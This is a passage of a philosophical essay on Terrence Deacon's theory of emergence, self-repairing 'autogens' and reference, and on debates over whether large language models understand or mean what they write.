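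Fodor also argues that emergence tends to leave the mind without any effects. If neurons do all the causing, it is hard to see how a belief could cause anything. Constraints avoid this problem because they affect what happens, as when an engine cannot run without its cylinder. But an autogen's shell would re-form because C and F were in the same place, whether or not any part of the autogen was about anything. For aboutness to have effects of its own, Deacon has to show that it consists in constraints of this kind.

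### From self-repair to reference

He begins with function. The shell has the function of holding the catalysts together because doing so helps produce more such shells. No designer has to assign it this function.

Anything that has a function can fail at it. A shell may close without enclosing any catalysts, or break open where there are no raw materials. In *Shannon-Boltzmann-Darwin*, Deacon follows the philosopher Mark Bickhard in judging such failures by the system's present organisation. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan had instead explained function roughly by what natural selection favoured in the past. An advantage of Deacon's version is that it would apply even to the first autogen, which had no ancestors.

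Deacon's argument depends mostly on the next step, from failure to reference. He describes a break in the shell as a sign of the autogen's possible nonexistence. He calls the renewed reactions the "interpretant", the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for the response that interprets a sign. If he is right, the regress of inner readers ends with these chemical reactions, because nobody has to read them.

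But something can fail without being wrong about anything, as a heart does when it stops. Self-repair doesn't seem to be enough for reference either. A chipped salt crystal can grow back in a strong enough salt solution, and hardly anyone would say that the chip was a sign to the crystal of its possible nonexistence. Deacon can point out that an autogen, unlike the crystal, makes some of its own ingredients. This explains why an autogen might survive in more places, but not why its repairs are about anything.

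Fodor's charge of circularity is that an account of purpose cannot take aboutness for granted, because a mechanism with a function is "supposed to do something", which already involves aboutness. The five chemical steps are not circular, since they involve only reactions, collisions and shells. The problem arises when Deacon says that the repair represents the danger of extinction "to the system" because it counters that danger. If he means only that the reactions tend to keep the autogen in existence, he has not yet explained reference, and if he means more, he has assumed it.

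Deacon's case is stronger for a slightly more complicated autogen. D molecules attach to sites on the outside of its shell, and each attached molecule weakens the shell, so the autogen tends to open where D is plentiful. Over many generations, natural selection would favour shells that opened at the most useful concentration. Deacon treats the weakening of the shell as a sign of how suitable the surroundings are.

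If a useless molecule with the same shape as D attached to this autogen's shell, the shell would open and the catalysts would drift away. This looks much more like an error than a stopped heart does, because the shell would be responding to the useless molecule as it normally responds to D.

In a third version, Deacon tries to explain how one molecule could become about other molecules. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 21 with seven kinds of molecule to 190 with twenty, and most of the possible reactions are useless or harmful. He imagines a long chain, similar to RNA, to which the catalysts attach in a fixed order, so that useful reactions between neighbours happen more often. The chain's structure would then record which reactions had helped. The theorist Howard Pattee cautioned that the chemistry becomes more speculative with each version, and Deacon disputes this only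 for the simplest one.

### Whether survival can settle what a sign is about

Even with the useless molecule, it is unclear what the error was. The weakened shell might have meant that D was present or that this was a good place to open, both of which would be false. It might also have meant only that something with D's shape was present, which would be true. The harm to the autogen shows that opening was a mistake, but not which of these the weakened shell meant. Natural selection doesn't determine this either if D, its shape and good places to open had always occurred together.

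Deacon gives a real example of the same difficulty. A few trees near an office where he once worked stood beside an automatic streetlamp and a ventilation outlet, and they dropped their leaves much later than other trees of the same species. They seemed to be mistaking the season, but Deacon argues that one could also call their interpretation correct, because the lamp and the warm air reliably indicated local conditions that affected the trees' metabolism. On this view, the present benefit to the tree matters more than what the mechanism evolved to detect.

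We may be able to judge from the benefit whether keeping the leaves was a good response, but not what the response was about. If the ventilation breaks down and a frost damages the leaves, the damage is the same whether the tree was wrong about the season, the temperature or the coming frost. False beliefs can also be beneficial. A hiker who takes every stick for a snake may be safer than one who looks more carefully, even though most of the first hiker's beliefs about snakes are false.

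Deacon expects reference to be inexact. He thinks past use eliminates some possibilities and leaves the others open, so a word and what it refers to are only loosely correlated. This is how he explains why people easily understand new uses of "shadow", such as "a shadow of doubt" or "a rain shadow". The view is also plausible for trees, since there may be no fact about whether a tree's response concerns the season or the temperature.

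It is less plausible for many thoughts. The thought that George Washington slept at an inn is about Washington, even if believing that Jefferson slept there would be just as good for the inn's business. Deacon acknowledges in the same essay that biological function is "clearly not sufficient" to explain the kind of representation that words provide.

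## Large language models: whether they understand what they write

A large language model is a neural network trained, mostly on text that people wrote, to estimate which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. To write a reply, a computer repeatedly runs the network, picks a likely next piece and adds it to the text.

Because Deacon grants that biological function cannot explain words on its own, his case against language models needs an account of how words refer. He outlined one in a talk at New York University in March 2023. The talk's abstract, in Coble's *Recordings for N. Katherine Hayles and Terrence W. Deacon Event* (2023), calls it a caricature to treat a symbol as a token mapped onto a thing by convention. Deacon instead uses Peirce's three kinds of sign. An icon refers by likeness, as a drawing of a fire does, and an index by a physical connection, as smoke does. A symbol,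 such as the word "fire", refers by convention, but Deacon holds that it can do so only by relying on icons and indices. For example, someone who reads that a house burned down has seen flames before and could look for the soot.

A model trained only on text can't observe flames or soot, but it has some indirect connection to fires, since "smoke" and "fire" occur together in writing largely because smoke and fire occur together in the world. Historians similarly know George Washington only through documents and other remains. Hayles, in *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, cites an argument by Leif Weatherby and Brian Justie that the lists of numbers representing words inside a model already work as indices. Deacon could answer that these lists point only to other words, and that historians have at least met some people. This answer is weaker for models also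 trained on photographs, since a photograph both resembles what it shows and is physically connected to it.

In *How Abstractions Impact Ecological Crisis with Terrence Deacon (Part 1)*, a 2025 Hunger for Wholeness interview with Ilia Delio, Deacon says that "artificial intelligence" is a terrible name for what is only a simulation of intelligence. He thinks simulated intelligence contains no mind, value or truth except what people impose on it, just as a simulated solar system contains no gravity or mass. The comparison isn't decisive, because a simulated multiplication of seven by eight still gives 56. Deacon would have to show that intelligence is more like a solar system than like multiplication in this respect.

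In the second half of Hunger for Wholeness' interview *How to "Fall Up" into a Collective Future with Terrence Deacon*, Deacon fears that people could become fascinated by AI as Narcissus was by his reflection, which he took for another person and stared at until he died. Deacon expects AI to be useful, just as mirrors help people look after their bodies. But he thinks people will combine brains and computers badly if they believe both do the same thing. He is considering "Why Computers Don't Think and Brains Don't Compute" as a subtitle for a later book.

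He is blunter in The Trajectory's *AI Is a "Deep Fake of Intelligence"*, an interview that was online by May 2026. According to the host's summary, he argues that language models simulate language convincingly "without wanting, knowing, or caring about what is true". On Deacon's theory, knowing is connected to caring because a system can be right or wrong by its own standard only if something is at stake for it. This doesn't require an interest in each particular fact, since a bored railway clerk may still know when the last train leaves.

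### The comparison with DNA

Pourdavood, Jacob and Deacon (2025), in *Large Language Models as symbolic DNA of cultural dynamics*, reject both the idea that language models are autonomous intelligences and the idea that they are mere programmed mimicry. They propose that a model does for human culture roughly what DNA does for a cell, and they name four features that the two share. With some examples added, the comparison looks like this:

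| Feature | DNA | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | It preserves patterns that were useful to earlier cells, without the cells themselves | It preserves patterns in what people wrote, without the lives in which they wrote it |
| Externalization | It is a stable molecule, separate from most of the reactions it influences | It is a set of numbers stored outside anyone's head |
| Decompression | A cell uses genes to make proteins, which help to build a body | People prompt the model and interpret the text that comes out |
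| Recursion | Organisms that do well pass on their DNA, with changes | People use the text in new work, which may become training data |

Pourdavood and colleagues call the compressed patterns "fossils" of meaningful activity. They think the patterns become meaningful only when people reinterpret them, and that language models are useful mainly for helping humanity reflect on itself and try out new hypotheses where little is at stake.

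The comparison fits Deacon's view of life. He denies that DNA is a blueprint, and in his most elaborate autogen the RNA-like chain only records which reactions had helped a system that already maintained itself. DNA in a test tube builds nothing, and a model's numbers likewise produce no text while they are only stored on a disk. A model trained on text also could not have existed before people who used language.

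The comparison with DNA has a problem at the decompression step. A cell makes a chain of amino acids, which folds into a protein that may help switch on another gene, all without a person taking part. *Toward a biosemiotics framework for AI* (Lacková Bennett, 2025), a commentary on Pattee's reply to Deacon, treats folding as a fundamental activity of signs. If the interpreter of DNA is a chemical mechanism, the comparison gives no reason why the interpreter of a language model must be human. A computer already does the first part of the decompression when it turns the model's numbers into sentences, and if the output is a program, another computer can run it before anyone reads it. To exclude these machines, Deacon has to add that cells maintain themselves and computers do not. He has argued for that elsewhere, but the comparison with DNA doesn't support it.

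Another difference, according to *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), is that the genetic code is almost independent of context, because a given triplet of DNA letters nearly always stands for the same amino acid, whereas the meaning of a word often depends on the words around it. This difference matters less than it may seem to, because the code covers only the step from DNA to amino acids, and a protein's role in the body depends a great deal on which cell makes it and when.

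Language models tend to get worse when developers train them on the output of earlier models, which gives Deacon some support. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) explains the decline with a theory of how human languages evolve. Each generation has to learn the language from limited examples, which favours simplicity. People also need to talk about different things, which favours variety. Without the need to communicate, a language could shrink towards a single word for everything, which would be easy to learn but useless. The paper reports tests of five of the theory's predictions on two language models, which showed the same trade-off between compression and communication.

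This suggests that the patterns in a model stay useful because people keep using language to communicate. However, the theory requires only that somebody or something communicate, whether or not it is alive.

### Meaning in partnership with people

Hayles, who debated Deacon in New York the day after his talk, uses his own framework to argue against his conclusion. In her 2019 essay, she calls his requirement that a system be autonomous to make meanings "biologism". She gives the example of a vision system for docking with a satellite, which she says makes meanings without being autonomous. The system estimates the satellite's position from camera images, builds a symbolic description of the scene, interprets the description using stored knowledge and plans what to do. Hayles applies Deacon's term "teleodynamic" to the system because it works towards a goal.

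This isn't what Deacon means by the word, since a successful docking doesn't repair the cameras. Hayles says openly that in computers, design and purpose take the place of survival and reproduction, and for Deacon that is why the purpose belongs to the designers.

Her idea of partnership gives her a better argument. A heart cannot maintain itself outside a body either, yet it has a function because it helps keep the whole organism alive. People and computers might form a larger whole in which engineers maintain the machines and the machines help the engineers make a living. Deacon could accept this, but it would not give him a reason to say that computers understand anything, since a heart helps keep a thinking organism alive without having thoughts itself.

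In her later essay on language models, Hayles relies less on partnership. She counts a system as cognitive if it senses, interprets, responds flexibly, anticipates and learns, and she argues that language models do all five. She admits that they cannot sense the data centers that run them, but she thinks they sense a "conceptual" environment, which they construct from their training texts.

Hayles illustrates what her criteria exclude with an 1853 experiment in which Eduard Pflüger removed frogs' brains and put acid on their bellies. A leg still moved to wipe the acid away. Hayles calls this an automatic response, not cognition, but she also reports that when Pflüger cut off that leg, the other leg made the same movement, which looks fairly flexible. Deacon would presumably judge both the frog and the language model the other way, since he thinks even an autogen could interpret a sign and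 a computer cannot. They disagree about whether meaning depends on what a system can do or on whether it keeps itself in existence, and Hayles's criteria assume the former.

### Meaning from relations among concepts

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) gives an account of meaning that requires neither self-maintenance nor a human partner. It starts from a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus eavesdrops on two people and learns to use their words correctly but could not identify a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean.

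Piantadosi and Hill reply that people often know what a word means without knowing everything it refers to. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass, too small to see or larger than a house, and nobody has considered all the possibilities. Very roughly, something is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. On this theory, a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, such as payment and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill cite Deacon's own earlier work on the importance of such relations.

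Piantadosi and Hill think language models have learned many of these roles. In one study they describe, a model trained on text recovered key parts of the geometry of colour, meaning roughly which colours are similar. Other research found that after a few examples linking words to the world, models could match their own structure to the world's. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that the models understand words exactly as people do. They treat reference as one part of a word's role, which matters for some concepts and not others.

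Their simplest example shows why relations alone may not be enough. They say that a symbol means AND only if it combines in the right way with symbols for TRUE and FALSE. But a circuit that computes AND under one reading of its voltages computes OR under the other. If AND is swapped with OR and TRUE with FALSE throughout, all the rules that connect them still hold, so the rules do not determine which symbol means which. Something else must determine that, such as the fact that people usually assert what they take to be true.

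A whole language has far more relations than this, and there are probably few ways to swap its words without anyone noticing. The research on colour also suggests that a little contact with the world can settle much of what words refer to. Deacon seems to be right that symbols need some connection to things, but that connection may not need to be extensive.

Deacon could also object that the relations came from people. Piantadosi and Hill agree that text contains clues to human concepts because human concepts produced it. But children also learn most of their concepts from other people, and nobody concludes that children's thoughts belong to their teachers. Once the relations are inside a model and affect what it writes, their human origin doesn't show that only outsiders can interpret them.

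### Meaningful sentences without thoughts

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod argues in *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality* (2024) that a sentence might have a meaning even if whatever produced it understood nothing. He points out that sentences depend on an existing language for what they are about in a way that thoughts do not. People who never met George Washington can refer to him by joining a practice of using his name, and Grindrod thinks a language model's output can be meaningful in a similar way.

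In *The Outputs of Large Language Models Are Meaningless* (2025), Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. They accept that people can still learn truths from the output, much as one can learn a tree's age from its rings.

Grindrod's view seems more plausible, because a chatbot's sentence can be false in a way that a tree ring can't. If a chatbot writes that the last train leaves at midnight when it leaves at eleven, the sentence is false. Deacon can accept this, since he would expect a sentence that borrows its meaning from English speakers to be false by their standards. The chatbot may still have understood nothing about trains.

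*Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) argues that a model could understand without being conscious, because the structure of meaning is distinct from the experience of meaning. Deacon's talk suggests otherwise, since he wanted to replace Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" with "I feel therefore I'm real." In Searle's Chinese Room, the person is conscious but doesn't understand Chinese, which suggests that consciousness is not enough for understanding but leaves open whether it is necessary.

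Chen, Grimm and colleagues write more cautiously in *Machine understanding* that language models "appear to possess some understanding of language". There is now very good evidence that the models understand in the sense of being able to use words, draw inferences and answer new questions. But if understanding also means that the words matter to the system, good answers are not the right kind of evidence for it.

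### A new algorithm

The difference is clear in a result from November 2026 about minimum spanning trees. Suppose a company has a list of possible cables between towns, each with a price, and wants to connect all the towns for the least money. The cheapest set of cables that does this is a minimum spanning tree. Computer scientists had long wanted a method that always finds one in linear time, meaning that if the list doubles in length, the work at most roughly doubles. Since the 1990s they had known a method that relies on random choices, but not one that works without them.

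The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had posted a paper with such a method on 23 November. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", using OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, with minimal intellectual help from people. They said their own part was to check, simplify and clarify its output.

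This is hard to dismiss as evidence of ability, because nobody had found a solution that the model could have copied from its training data. Deacon's comparison to a mirror fits poorly here, since a mirror shows only what is already in front of it. Pourdavood and colleagues wrote that the significance of language models does not lie in rivalling human intelligence, but the three authors report that the model did the inventive part here and that they did the checking. Pourdavood and colleagues could say that the model recombined fragments of earlier mathematics, but human mathematicians do that too.

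The result is weaker evidence about meaning. The algorithm is correct whether or not anything was at stake for the model or it had ever had contact with a town or a cable. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case for Piantadosi and Hill, because a network in the mathematical sense consists only of points, links and costs. Unlike a coconut, it has nothing to recognise by sight. If a concept is a role in reasoning, it is reasonable to think that the model had the concept of a spanning tree, but that doesn't show that it has the concept of a coconut to the same degree.

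Even so, the case makes it harder to defend the claim that computers don't think. Either the model's work on the problem was thinking, and thinking does not require a living thing, or a machine can solve a problem that had defeated experts for decades without thinking. Deacon can choose the second option, but much of what computationalists wanted to explain was how a physical system could reason its way to an answer, and the model does that. The case does less to challenge the other half of his subtitle, because a computer that solves a problem by computing doesn't show that a brain would solve it in the same way.

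### What a machine would need

In these interviews, Deacon is talking about today's AI, not every machine that could be built. His theory does not seem to rule out an artificial system with meanings of its own. Constraints can stay the same when the material changes, so it should not matter whether the system is made of carbon compounds. Nor should it matter that somebody made it. If chemists assembled a working autogen in a laboratory, it would repair itself just as one formed by chance in the sea would, and Deacon could hardly deny that it was teleodynamic.

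Such an autogen would not understand English. By Deacon's standards, a machine that understood language would have to produce and repair the parts it depends on, and its interpretations would have to affect whether it succeeds in doing so. It would also need icons and indices to support its symbols. A self-repairing robot with a language model would not qualify if the model played no part in the repairs.

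In an experiment reported in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026), several language models with no memory of their own shared a store of text that gradually became corrupted. They kept rereading, summarising and rewriting the useful parts, so the text stayed coherent for much longer than any one passage would have lasted. As with an autogen, a pattern outlived the material that carried it, and no person had to interpret the text. But the rewriting maintained only the text. The models and computers did not depend on it, and would have kept working if the whole store had turned to nonsense.

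Anil Seth reaches a similar conclusion about consciousness in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He considers conscious AI unlikely on current trajectories but thinks it becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

It is harder to see why becoming more lifelike should make a model's sentences mean something to it. Suppose engineers put a language model in charge of a factory that makes its replacement parts, and the factory closes if the model misreads too many orders. Misreading an order would now be bad for the system itself, as Deacon requires. But the model could contain the same numbers as before and write the same sentence about George Washington. Deacon would have to explain how the risk of closure made that sentence mean something to the model when it had meant nothing before.
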